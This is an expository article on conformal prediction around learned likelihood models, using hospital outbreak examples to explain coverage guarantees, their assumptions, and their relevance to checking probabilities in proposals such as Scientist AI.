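# Conformal prediction around learned probabilistic models: what its coverage guarantee assumes and what it can certify

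## Scoring hypotheses with a learned model, and how its uncertainty is checked

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for measuring how far to trust a model's predictions. It gives a set of candidate answers instead of the model's single answer, and the user decides beforehand how often that set should contain the true one, such as nine times in ten. The method works with any predictive model, including a neural network that nobody can interpret, and the guarantee holds even if the model is wrong. It needs cases with known answers, and those cases and the new one must be exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would leave their joint probability distribution unchanged.

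The textbook examples are mostly labels and quantities, such as the animal in a photograph or the temperature at some location. Researchers now also use neural networks to judge explanations, where mistakes are harder to see.

### Three hypotheses and one wrong likelihood

Suppose forty patients in a hospital start vomiting within two days. The investigators write down three possible explanations, each in a plain sentence: the salad served on Monday carried bacteria, a virus passed from person to person, or the water tank held contaminated water. They have ward records showing who fell ill, where and when. A neural network takes the records and one explanation as input and returns the probability of such records if that explanation were true. Statisticians call this probability the likelihood of the explanation, and a model that returns it is a likelihood model.

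A likelihood is not yet the probability that the explanation is true. For that the investigators also need a prior, the probability they gave each explanation before they looked at the records. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and divides by the total over all the explanations *h′* under consideration:

p(*h* | data) = p(*h*) · p(data | *h*) / Σ p(*h′*) · p(data | *h′*)

The result is the posterior, the probability of each explanation given the data. In the table below, the first posterior uses the network's likelihoods. The second changes only the salad's likelihood, from the network's 0.02 to the correct value of 0.06.

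| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood from the network | Posterior | Correct likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Virus | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Water tank | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

The network's numbers rank the virus first, so the hospital isolates patients, but the correct numbers rank the salad first, and the hospital should be inspecting its kitchen. A smaller error would also have put the wrong hypothesis first, because the salad ranks first whenever its likelihood is above 0.036. The error changes all three posteriors, because they share a denominator, but the odds of virus to water tank stay at three to one. The mistake is in one output of the network, so nobody could find it by reading the three explanations, which are clear, or by redoing the arithmetic.

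Existing systems differ in how much of the score a person can inspect. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes a guessing game in which the hypotheses are animals. A language model is asked whether each animal fits all the questions and answers so far. The probability of "Yes" is the animal's score, and scaling the scores to sum to one gives the posterior. Any animal that scores below 0.2 is dropped from the pool, so a scoring error can remove the right answer.

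*Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) ranks scientific hypotheses by a language model's logits, the raw numbers from which the model computes the probability of each next token. One of its two scores measures how probable the wording of the hypothesis is in its context. This likelihood differs from the one in the table, which is the probability of the data given the hypothesis, and fluent wording might raise the score regardless of the evidence. The second score uses the logits before normalisation, so it can differ between two hypotheses whose wording is equally probable. The two scores can therefore rank the same hypotheses differently.

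The likelihood can instead be made explicit. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026), every hypothesis consists of an English description and a Python program, and the program determines the likelihood. A language model proposes the hypotheses, but an explicit formula reduces the weight of those that fit the data badly, and anyone who doubts the ranking can read the code. In *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026), a language model makes predictions under each hypothesis, and a written formula compares them with known labels. A reader can check the formula and the labels, but not how the network got from the hypothesis to its prediction.

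*Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026) reports one case of a reversal like the one in the hospital example. A language model put almost all its probability on state B, while an independent reference model put most of its probability on state A. Two phrases in the prompt pointed literally to B, but the reference model combined all five pieces of evidence with the prior. A correction fitted on separate cases moved much of the missing probability back to A. One case cannot show how often this happens, and the error was visible only because the study had a reference model for comparison.

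### What the Scientist AI proposal asks of a posterior

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that explains the world and answers questions about it without pursuing goals of its own. One part generates theories in a form that people can read, and a neural network, the "inference machine", answers questions by averaging over those theories. The averaging is meant to make the system safer. If two theories explain the data equally well and only one predicts that an action will do harm, the system should report a non-negligible probability of harm, whereas an ordinary network might settle on either theory with high confidence. The average depends heavily on how the theories are weighted, which is determined by their priors and likelihoods. The prior is fairly easy to inspect because it falls exponentially with the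 length of the theory, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. Nobody can compute the likelihood exactly for broad theories, and Bengio and colleagues expect the inference machine to estimate it. They write that this machine "does not need to be as interpretable" as the theories.

An auditor of such a system could read each theory and still not see why one outranked another. Bengio and colleagues expect the network to underestimate the likelihood of theories that take a lot of computation to apply, so for large molecules it would rank a rough chemical theory above the equations of quantum physics. They see this as a sensible adaptation to limited computing power, and for making predictions it may well be. But it makes the ranking harder to check, because a theory might rank low due to the evidence against it or only because its implications take a lot of computation to work out.

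The more recent design, which Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, keeps this feature. A Predictor assigns probabilities to statements in natural language, and an Explainer proposes further statements relevant to a question. The Predictor itself evaluates whether those further statements are true. The paper calls the Predictor honest, meaning that it is calibrated and that the consequences of an answer play no part in producing it. An honest Predictor can still be mistaken, and the paper's formal safety argument concerns how rare dangerous Predictors are, not whether a given score is right.

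### Calibrated probabilities and sets that cover

"Calibrated" has a definite meaning, and it applies to stated probabilities. LawZero, the organisation developing Scientist AI, gives an example of the Predictor's output in LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*: for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, the Predictor might return 0.05. The day will turn out wet or dry, and neither outcome would show that 0.05 was the right number. A check needs many statements that received the same probability. If 5 percent of the statements rated 0.05 come true, and 60 percent of those rated 0.6, and so on up the scale, the probabilities are calibrated. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) gives the condition for yes-or-no questions as

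E[*Y* | *f*(*X*) = *p*] = *p*

where *f*(*X*) is the model's probability for the input *X*, and *Y* is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) points out that neither learning to predict the next token nor tuning to human preferences requires a language model's stated probability for an answer to match how often such answers are right. Scaling the outputs to sum to one does not ensure this match either, because the scaling does not use observed outcomes. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* nevertheless cites such scaling as its reason for describing its normalised score as reflecting a "calibrated probability estimate". A calibrated model can also be uninformative. If half of all hospital outbreaks come from food, a model that always gives food a probability of 0.5 is calibrated even though it makes no use of the ward records.

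Coverage is the probability that a set produced by some procedure contains the true value. Two kinds of set are very common.

A credible set is built from a posterior by adding hypotheses, usually the most probable first, until they hold a stated share of the probability. In the hospital example, an 80 percent credible set from the network's posterior contains the virus and the salad, which together have probability 0.82. The corrected posterior gives the same set, with probability 0.89, even though the network's error had reversed the order of the two hypotheses. At 50 percent the sets differ, because the network's posterior gives only the virus and the corrected one only the salad. The 80 percent is a share of the model's own probability, and nobody has checked it against outbreaks whose causes are known.

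A conformal prediction set depends on that comparison. Suppose the investigators have a calibration set of files on 500 earlier outbreaks in which laboratory tests settled the cause, and that nobody used these files to train the network. For each outbreak, they compute a nonconformity score for the true cause, which is larger the worse that cause fits according to the model. One minus the cause's posterior probability is one such score. Suppose the score was 0.75 or less in about 90 percent of the files. The prediction set for the new outbreak then contains every explanation that scores 0.75 or less, which again means the virus and the salad. With a small correction for the finite number of files, such sets contain the true cause at least 90 percent of the time, provided that the new outbreak is exchangeable with the old ones. The miscoverage level, α, is the share of misses the investigators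 have agreed to accept, here 10 percent.

A model's calibration does not determine whether a procedure that uses it reaches its target coverage. Suppose each of 100 patients has one of two possible diagnoses, and a badly calibrated model always gives its preferred diagnosis a probability of 0.99 but is right for about 80 patients. If a procedure reports both diagnoses for a randomly chosen half of the patients and only the preferred one for the rest, its report includes the correct diagnosis for all 50 patients in the first half and, on average, 40 in the second. Its coverage is 90 percent, even though the model is still badly calibrated. A model that stated 0.8 each time would be calibrated, but reporting only its preferred diagnosis would give 80 percent coverage and miss a 90 percent target.

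The coverage figure also describes the procedure before it is applied to a particular case. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) stresses this under the heading "Confidence says less than probability". It observes that with two possible labels, a valid 95 percent method may sometimes return both labels and sometimes neither. A set with both labels is certain to contain the true one and an empty set is certain to miss it, so once a user has seen either set, 95 percent is no longer a fair price for a bet that the set is right.

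### Where conformal prediction came from

Conformal prediction grew out of a limitation of support vector machines, classifiers that Vladimir Vapnik had helped to develop. These machines separate two classes with a boundary that depends on only a few training examples, called support vectors. Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (2013) noted in *Learning by Transduction*, a 1998 conference paper whose online copy dates from 2013, that the machines classified very well but gave no practicable estimate of how far to trust a particular prediction. The known error bound involved an average over the data distribution, which the user did not know.

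They addressed this by adding the new example to the training data under each label in turn. Suppose the example is a handwritten digit, either a 2 or a 7. If labelling it 7 makes it a support vector, and only 5 percent of all the examples are support vectors, then it can be a 7 only if a one-in-twenty event has occurred, so the prediction "2" gets a confidence of 95 percent. Gammerman and colleagues compared a failure of such a prediction to a £1 ticket winning £20 in a fair lottery. They tested the method on American postal digits, with 800 for training and 100 for testing. Their own prediction rule made five errors and left one digit undecided, while the ordinary support vector machine made one error. Their lasting conclusion from this small test was to keep the better predictor and attach the confidence measure to its output.

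A year later, *Transduction with Confidence and Credibility* (Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk, 1999) added a second number, credibility, to indicate how reliable the data behind a prediction were. The most widely used version today, which sets calibration cases aside so that the model needs training only once, dates from 2002. Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" in December 2003, while he and Vovk were working on *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer, 2005), which set out the theory. It was the first book on the subject, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024).

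Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, present conformal prediction for users such as doctors, who rely on a network that they did not build and cannot inspect. The network's outputs look like probabilities but are not guaranteed to be accurate, since the network may have overfitted its training data. To apply conformal prediction, the user needs perhaps 500 fresh cases with known answers and a few lines of code. The user does not have to inspect the network's internals, retrain it or assume anything about the shape of the data's distribution, and the coverage guarantee holds for a finite number of cases.

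In the Scientist AI proposal, Bengio and colleagues suggest handling the errors of an imperfectly trained inference machine by placing confidence intervals around its probabilities and making the safety threshold stricter when an interval is wide. They cite Angelopoulos and Bates's tutorial on conformal prediction for the technique. The known answers in the tutorial's opening example are recorded image labels, such as "fox squirrel", but an interval around a probability would have to cover a number that no one has recorded.

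## How conformal prediction guarantees coverage

The coverage guarantee comes from a fact about ranks. If twenty different numbers arrive in random order, the last one is equally likely to have any rank, so it is among the eighteen smallest nine times in ten. In conformal prediction, the first nineteen numbers could be nonconformity scores from calibration cases, and the twentieth could be the score of the true answer in a new case. That answer is unknown, but a set that keeps every candidate whose score would be among the eighteen smallest will contain it nine times in ten.

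### Split conformal prediction step by step

Split conformal prediction is the version that sets calibration cases aside. Write *n* for the number of calibration cases, *x* for an input, such as the ward records of an outbreak, and *y* for a candidate answer. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the model on data that include none of the calibration cases, and choose a nonconformity score *s*(*x*, *y*) that uses the trained model.
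2. Compute the score of the true answer in every calibration case.
3. Sort these *n* scores and take the *k*-th smallest as the threshold, where *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. For a new input, keep every candidate whose score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose a small hospital has files on 19 earlier outbreaks with known causes and accepts a miscoverage level of α = 0.1. Then *k* = 20 × 0.9 = 18. The score is one minus the model's probability for the cause, and the 18th smallest of the 19 scores turns out to be 0.80. In a new outbreak the model considers four explanations:

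| Explanation | Probability from the model | Score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0.55 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Virus | 0.25 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Water tank | 0.15 | 0.85 | No |
| Cleaning chemical | 0.05 | 0.95 | No |

The prediction set contains the salad and the virus. The 90 percent coverage comes from the threshold's position among the 19 old scores. The procedure never adds up the model's probabilities, so it is a coincidence that the probabilities of the salad and the virus sum to the threshold, 0.80.

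For a numerical answer, a common score is the distance between the candidate and the model's prediction. If the threshold for a temperature forecast is 2.1 degrees, the prediction set contains every temperature within 2.1 degrees of the forecast.

### Why the new score has a random rank

The argument requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable. Write *Z*(*i*) for the input and true answer of case *i*, with the new case as number *n* + 1. The cases are exchangeable if, for every permutation σ of the numbers from 1 to *n* + 1, the two sequences

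(*Z*(1), …, *Z*(*n* + 1)) and (*Z*(σ(1)), …, *Z*(σ(*n* + 1)))

have the same joint distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution always meet this condition, but exchangeable cases can also depend on one another. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives an example with two variables that are each 0 or 1. The outcomes (0, 1) and (1, 0) have probability 3/8 each, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) have probability 1/8 each. Swapping the variables changes nothing, yet if the first is 0, the second is 1 with probability 3/4.

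The user fixes the score function before looking at any calibration case and applies it to every case, so the *n* + 1 scores are exchangeable too. If no two scores are equal, their (*n* + 1)! possible orders are equally likely. The new score has any given rank, say fourth smallest, in *n*! of these orders, so each rank has probability *n*!/(*n* + 1)! = 1/(*n* + 1).

The new score is at or below the threshold exactly when fewer than *k* calibration scores lie below it, which means that its rank among all *n* + 1 scores is *k* or lower. Adding up the probabilities of those *k* ranks gives

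P(the set contains the true answer) = *k*/(*n* + 1).

Since *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, the coverage lies between two bounds:

1 − α ≤ *k*/(*n* + 1) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1).

*On the universal distribution of the coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) gives the proof in essentially this form. With 19 calibration cases and *k* = 18, the coverage is 18/20, or exactly 90 percent.

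The "+ 1" in the formula for *k* is the small correction for a finite number of files. Suppose the hospital had 20 files and used the 18th smallest score because 18 is 90 percent of 20. Its coverage would be 18/21, or 85.7 percent, because the new score has 21 possible ranks. The formula instead gives the 19th smallest score, for a coverage of 19/21, or 90.5 percent.

Ties between scores cannot reduce coverage below 1 − α, but they can raise it well above the upper bound that holds without ties. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves that coverage exceeds this bound by at most the probability that the new score equals one of the calibration scores. In the extreme case, a model gives every candidate the same score, which equals the threshold, so the prediction set contains every candidate and coverage is 100 percent.

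The proof makes no assumption about the model's accuracy. A poor model gives large scores to true answers, which raises the threshold and usually enlarges the sets. The upper bound limits how far coverage can exceed the target, but not how many candidates a set can contain.

The proof depends on keeping the calibration cases out of every earlier decision. If some of the 19 files had been in the training data, the model would probably fit them better than it fits new outbreaks, and the threshold would be too low. The threshold can also be too low when the model was not trained on the files. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* includes an exercise in which a user calibrates two models and keeps the one with the smaller average error on the calibration set. Coverage of 1 − α is then no longer guaranteed, because the user chose the model partly because it happened to fit those cases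 well. Using a separate set of cases to choose the model avoids the problem.

### Full conformal prediction

If a hospital with 38 settled outbreaks sets aside 19 for calibration and trains on the other 19, it gets a worse model and a less stable threshold than if it could use all 38 for both purposes. But it cannot use the same cases for both, because a threshold computed from the training cases would probably be too low.

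Full conformal prediction gets around this by putting the new case into the training data as well. Its true answer is unknown, so the user tries every candidate in turn:

1. Add the new input to the *n* known cases, with the candidate as its supposed answer.
2. Train the model on all *n* + 1 cases.
3. Use this model to score all *n* + 1 cases.
4. Keep the candidate if its score is no larger than the *k*-th smallest of the other *n* scores.

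The early experiment with handwritten digits followed the same idea.

When the candidate is the true answer, the enlarged data set consists of *n* + 1 real, exchangeable cases, and the model treats the new one like all the others. The rank argument then applies as before. The models trained with wrong candidates do not affect coverage, only how many wrong candidates stay in the set.

The coverage guarantee holds only if training treats all the cases symmetrically, so that reordering the data leaves each case's score unchanged. For example, a contrived method could give a score of 1 to whichever case comes last in the file and 0 to every other case. The new case always comes last, so every candidate value for it scores 1 while all the known cases score 0. With enough known cases for a finite threshold, the prediction set is always empty and its coverage is zero, even though the data are exchangeable.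 A real training procedure could cause a milder version of this if it fitted early cases less closely than late ones and the new case always came first.

Split conformal prediction does not need symmetric training, because its score function is fixed before the calibration cases are used and so cannot depend on their order. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* treats the split method as a special case of the full one, in which the score for each of the *n* + 1 cases does not depend on the others. The split method requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable given the training data. This can hold even if a network's developers trained it in an unusual order or never disclosed how they trained it.

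Full conformal prediction also takes far more computation than the split method. With four explanations, the hospital would train four models for each new outbreak. An image classifier with 1,000 labels and 10,000 new images would need ten million training runs, while the split method needs one. When the answer is a number, there are infinitely many candidates, so users need shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model. Training a large neural network even once takes a lot of computation, so in practice users need the split method for these models.

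Both methods can also be written as a statistical test of each candidate. The conformal p-value of a candidate is

*p*(*y*) = (1 + the number of known cases that score at least as high as *y*) / (*n* + 1),

and the prediction set contains every candidate whose p-value is above α. In the outbreak example, suppose the largest of the 19 calibration scores is 0.90. One old score is at least as large as the water tank's 0.85, so the water tank has a p-value of 2/20 = 0.10, which is not above α, and it drops out. The virus scores 0.75, and at least two old scores are as large, so its p-value is at least 0.15 and it stays. A low p-value means that the case would look unusual among the earlier ones if the candidate were its true answer. It is not the probability that the candidate is true.

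### What a finite-sample guarantee buys

The guarantee of conformal prediction is finite-sample, meaning that it holds at every value of *n*. The hospital with 19 files gets coverage of at least 90 percent in the same sense as one with 19,000. Many standard margins of error become accurate only as the number of cases grows, and a user with 19 cases may not know how far off they are.

A very small calibration set can make the guarantee useless, however. If *k* is larger than *n*, there is no *k*-th smallest score, so the method sets the threshold to infinity and returns every possible answer. Such a set always contains the truth and tells the user nothing. To exclude anything, the user needs (*n* + 1)(1 − α) ≤ *n*, which rearranges to

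*n* ≥ 1/α − 1.

A miscoverage level of 0.1 therefore requires at least 9 calibration cases, 0.01 requires 99 and 0.001 requires 999. With exactly 999 cases and α = 0.001, the threshold is the largest calibration score, so one file with a wrongly recorded cause could raise the threshold enough that the prediction sets include almost every candidate.

Very small miscoverage levels are therefore hard to achieve when true answers are scarce. A better model does not reduce the minimum, because the formula contains only *n* and α.

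### Coverage for one calibration set

The 90 percent is an average over which cases end up in the calibration set and which new case arrives. A hospital usually calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for years, so its long-run coverage depends on the calibration set it happened to get and may be higher or lower than 90 percent.

For independent, identically distributed cases with continuous scores, this variation has an exact formula. Let *F*(*t*) be the probability that the true answer in a random case scores at most *t*. With the threshold fixed, coverage is *F*(threshold). Applying *F* to the calibration scores turns them into *n* independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the coverage is the *k*-th smallest of *n* such numbers. That quantity has a known distribution:

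coverage for one calibration set ~ Beta(*k*, *n* + 1 − *k*).

The Beta distribution has mean *k*/(*n* + 1), as in the rank proof, and its formula doesn't depend on the model or the data distribution. If the scores have ties, coverage is still no more likely to fall below any given level than the formula implies.

With 1,000 calibration cases and α = 0.1, *k* is 901 and the standard deviation of the coverage is about 0.0095. Angelopoulos and Bates note that coverage will typically be between 0.88 and 0.92 and recommend roughly 1,000 cases for most purposes. Marques calculates that 860 cases are enough to keep coverage within two percentage points of 90 percent for 95 percent of calibration sets.

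Coverage varies much more for the hospital with 19 files. It follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution with a standard deviation of 0.065. About 42 percent of calibration sets give coverage below 90 percent, and about 8 percent give coverage below 80 percent. The average is still exactly 90 percent, because the other calibration sets give coverage above 90 percent.

Marques used a simulation to show how far coverage can fall with an unlucky draw of calibration data. He generated 10,000 data sets, each with 10 calibration cases and 1,000 future ones, and set the target at 80 percent. The guarantee puts average coverage between 80 and 89.1 percent, but in the worst run only 22.9 percent of the prediction sets contained the true answer. The method had worked as designed in that run, and a user could not have detected the low coverage from the calibration scores alone.

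Because all the new cases share one threshold, a miss also makes further misses more likely. Marques explains this with an urn. For the hospital with 19 files, the urn starts with 18 black balls for hits and 2 grey balls for misses. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. The chance of a miss in the first new outbreak is 2/20, or 10 percent. If the first prediction set misses, the chance of a miss in the next outbreak rises to 3/21, or about 14 percent, because the first miss is evidence that the threshold is too low.

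Exchangeability alone does not ensure that coverage for one calibration set will be near the target. Suppose an archive holds only twenty outbreaks, and someone shuffles them and uses nineteen for calibration. Those nineteen determine which outbreak is left, so its prediction set is certain either to contain the true cause or to miss it. Coverage given the calibration set is therefore 1 or 0, although it averages 90 percent over all shuffles. This is why *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* assumes independent, identically distributed data for the Beta result. Marques obtains the same distribution for exchangeable data with distinct scores, but he assumes an infinite sequence of future cases and measures the long-run share whose prediction sets contain the true answer.

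### Guarantees that hold for most calibration sets

A user who will calibrate only once may want some protection against an unlucky calibration set. A high-probability guarantee provides it by adding a second number, δ, the accepted risk of getting a calibration set whose coverage is too low:

P( P(miss | calibration set) ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability is the miss rate on future cases with the calibration set fixed, and the outer probability is over random draws of the calibration set. Guarantees of this form are often called PAC guarantees, for "probably approximately correct".

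Split conformal prediction can meet this condition for independent, identically distributed data if the user sets a stricter miscoverage level, calculated from the Beta distribution. With 1,000 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the ordinary threshold is the 901st smallest score, and nearly half of all calibration sets give coverage below 90 percent. To reduce that share to 5 percent, the user has to take the 916th smallest score. Average coverage then rises to 91.5 percent and the prediction sets become somewhat larger, which seems acceptable for a hospital that will rely on one threshold for years.

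The stronger guarantee also needs more calibration cases before the prediction sets can exclude anything. Even with the largest calibration score as the threshold, coverage falls below 1 − α with probability (1 − α)ⁿ for continuous scores, and this probability must be at most δ. The table compares the minimum numbers of cases.

| Miscoverage level α | Cases needed for the average guarantee | Cases needed with δ = 0.05 |
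|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 29 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 2,995 |

With 19 files, the hospital could therefore guarantee 90 percent coverage on average, but it could not be 95 percent confident that its own threshold achieves 90 percent coverage.

Other results bound the shortfall in coverage when the user keeps the ordinary miscoverage level. Duchi (2025), in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, starts from an inequality due to Vovk for the plain empirical quantile, without the "+ 1" correction. With probability at least 1 − exp(−2*n*γ²), coverage is at least 1 − α − γ. For 1,000 cases and 95 percent confidence, γ is 3.9 percentage points whatever the value of α. This bound is loose when α is small. At α = 0.01, for example, it allows a miss rate of 4.9 percent. Duchi proves a sharper bound, in which the allowed shortfall shrinks as α does, and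 this reduces the allowed miss rate in the example to about 2.3 percent. The exact Beta calculation is tighter than both for a single threshold and continuous scores, but Duchi's methods also extend to thresholds that vary with the input.

Full conformal prediction has no comparable guarantee that holds for every symmetric score function. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves this with an artificial example for inputs that have a continuous distribution. Each input gets a whole number, and each case scores 0 or 1 depending on the sum of all the other cases' numbers. For a new case, the other cases are the whole training set, so every new case gets the same score. For roughly a share α of large training sets, that score is 1 while most training cases score 0, and nearly every future prediction set misses the true outcome. The remaining training sets lead to almost no misses,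 so average coverage stays at the target. Score functions used in practice may behave much better, but showing this requires a further argument about the particular function.

High-probability guarantees can also cover errors other than a missing answer. In the outbreak example, leaving out a contaminated water tank might be worse than leaving out a salad the kitchen has already thrown away. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) lets the user assign a loss to each kind of error, as long as the loss never increases when the set grows. The method estimates the average loss at each threshold and adds a margin for sampling error to get an upper confidence bound. It then chooses a threshold at which this bound is below the user's limit. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the result is a tolerance region, a tool statisticians have used since the 1940s.

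Angelopoulos and Bates describe a related method, conformal risk control, which limits the loss only on average over calibration sets. Suppose patients can have several infections at once, and the loss is the share of a patient's infections that the set leaves out. With 1,000 calibration patients and a limit of 0.1, the method picks the threshold at which the average loss on those patients falls to 0.0991. The margin can be this small because the loss may exceed the limit for some calibration sets if lower losses for others offset it. A risk-controlling set needs a larger margin because the limit must hold for all but a share δ of calibration sets.

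## What a valid set does and does not say about the scores behind it

The rank argument works for any score function, including a useless one. Suppose the investigators list ten possible causes for every outbreak and replace the network with a program that gives each cause a random score between 0 and 1. They calibrate on 99 files with α = 0.1, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score among the true causes, which is 0.9 on average. Each cause then has a 90 percent chance of entering the set, so the set holds nine causes on average and includes the true one 90 percent of the time, as guaranteed. But the program's top choice is right in only 10 percent of outbreaks.

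If the investigators later learned the true causes and found that 90 percent of their sets had included the right one, they would have some evidence that the new outbreaks resembled the old ones and that their code worked. That coverage would be no evidence that the program's scores carried any information about what caused an outbreak. A network that ranked the true cause first nine times in ten could reach the same coverage with one cause per set.

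In *The ML uncertainty revolution is … now?*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica found it unintuitive that conformal prediction has no formal requirements for the score, and a little odd that people made such enthusiastic claims for a method whose usefulness depends so heavily on the choice of score. Angelopoulos replied in the comments that such methods might be better viewed as an "insurance policy" on top of a model that already handles uncertainty sensibly. He wrote that if the model is badly wrong and its scores don't separate easy cases from hard ones, average coverage is essentially all a user can hope for.

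### Same sets, different probabilities

Even a good scorer can attach badly wrong probabilities to its candidates without any effect on the sets. Conformal prediction only compares scores with one another. Let *q* be the threshold and *g* any strictly increasing function. Then

*s*(*x*, *y*) ≤ *q* exactly when *g*(*s*(*x*, *y*)) ≤ *g*(*q*),

and *g*(*q*) is also the *k*-th smallest of the transformed calibration scores. A user who transforms every score in this way therefore gets exactly the same sets.

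Suppose a model gives the salad a probability of 0.50 and the virus 0.25, and the calibrated set keeps every cause with a probability of at least 0.20. Raising all the model's probabilities to the fifth power, in the calibration files as well as in the new case, lowers the salad to 0.031, the virus to 0.00098 and the cut-off to 0.00032, so both causes stay in the set. But the odds of salad to virus rise from 2:1 to 32:1. A likelihood model could make this mistake by treating five copies of one observation as five independent observations.

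The new numbers no longer sum to one, and rescaling them within each outbreak can change the sets. Suppose one outbreak has two possible causes at 0.5 each, and another has three at 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The highest score is the same in both outbreaks. After taking the fifth power and rescaling, each cause in the first outbreak still has 0.5, but the leading cause in the second has 0.94, so a threshold can now separate them. Rescaling does not change the sets if the score is each cause's value divided by the highest value in the same outbreak, because the rescaling factor cancels.

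With that score, the network from the first hospital example would produce the same sets before and after the change, even though its probability for the virus would rise from 0.53 to 0.95 and its odds of virus to water tank would rise from 3:1 to 243:1. The change wouldn't affect a doctor who only needed a shortlist, but a doctor who used the odds to decide whether to close the kitchen or the ward could make a serious mistake.

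### What the size of a set shows

Set size depends on how good the scorer is. The random program needs nine causes out of ten for 90 percent coverage, so a scorer that reaches the same coverage with two on the same outbreaks must be using the records. Set size can also be measured on new outbreaks without knowing their true causes.

*Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016) proves that, among all methods with a given average coverage, the smallest sets on average come from keeping every label whose true conditional probability exceeds a fixed threshold. Adding a label to the set for some input enlarges that set by one and raises coverage for that input by the label's probability given the input. To reach the required average coverage with the smallest sets, a method should therefore include the most probable labels first, ranking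 them across all inputs together.

Suppose half of all outbreaks are easy, with true probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 for the three causes, and half are hard, with 0.52, 0.30 and 0.18. Including only the most likely cause in easy outbreaks and the two most likely in hard ones gives coverage of 98 percent and 82 percent respectively. Average coverage is 90 percent, and the sets contain 1.5 causes on average, the smallest average size that achieves this. Guaranteeing 90 percent coverage in the hard outbreaks too would require including all three causes there, which would raise the average size to 2.

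Nobody knows the true probabilities, so users use the model's estimates instead. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* shows that if these estimates converge to the true probabilities as the training data grow, the average set size converges to the minimum. The converse does not hold, because the fifth powers of the true probabilities, without renormalization, also give the smallest possible sets. A model's probabilities might therefore be badly wrong even when its sets are as small as possible.

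A large set is also ambiguous evidence about the scorer. If two causes are equally likely given everything in the records, even a perfect model must return both most of the time to reach 90 percent coverage. Its sets would contain 1.8 causes on average, the same as a random scorer's would with two candidates. Comparing two scorers on the same outbreaks is therefore more useful than judging one by its set size alone.

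Making sets small on average can also lower coverage for rare labels. Sadinle and colleagues describe two classes whose measurements follow bell curves centred at −1 and 1, both with a standard deviation of 1, where 95 percent of cases belong to the first class. The smallest sets with 90 percent overall coverage contain the true label for about 94 percent of cases in the common class but only about 9 percent in the rare one. Such sets would be of little use to a hospital testing for contaminated water if contamination were the rare class.

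Some sets can be empty. If a model ranks the true cause first 97 percent of the time and the user asks for 90 percent coverage, the threshold has to reject some true causes that the model ranked first, and the sets for those outbreaks are empty if no other cause passes. Sadinle and colleagues interpret empty sets as a sign that the classes are well separated and that the user could reasonably choose a higher coverage target. They suggest filling an empty set with an ordinary classifier's top choice, or lowering the thresholds gradually until no set is empty.

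### Choosing a score for a likelihood model

Several scores can be computed from a likelihood model, and they can give very different sets from the same likelihoods. The simplest is the negative logarithm of the likelihood, which is larger the worse a hypothesis fits, but it also grows with the amount of data. Suppose three candidate causes are equally common, and each patient's record has a probability of about 0.5 under the true cause and 0.3 under a wrong one. The likelihood of a cause is the product of these probabilities over all the patients.

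| | 10 patients | 40 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood of the true cause | 6.9 | 27.7 |
| Negative log-likelihood of a wrong cause | 12.0 | 48.2 |
| Posterior of the true cause | 0.99 | above 0.9999 |

If 80 percent of outbreaks have 10 patients and the rest have 40, the threshold for 90 percent coverage is about 27.7, in the middle of the true causes' scores in the large outbreaks. In a small outbreak every cause passes, because even the wrong causes score only 12. In a large outbreak the true cause passes about half the time, and otherwise the set is empty. Coverage is therefore 80 + 10 = 90 percent. But although the model separates the causes very well, the sets are useless in small outbreaks, and all the misses occur in large ones, where the evidence is strongest.

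Normalising over the candidates solves this. A factor that shrinks all the likelihoods in an outbreak also shrinks the total in Bayes' rule, so it cancels from the posterior. In the example, the true cause has a posterior of about 0.99 or more at either size, and a threshold in that range excludes every wrong cause. The posterior is also the natural choice for small sets, because it estimates the conditional probability in Sadinle and colleagues' theorem. That estimate needs a prior that matches how often each cause occurs, but a wrong prior would not affect coverage. When the answer is a number, the posterior predictive density can be used as the score.

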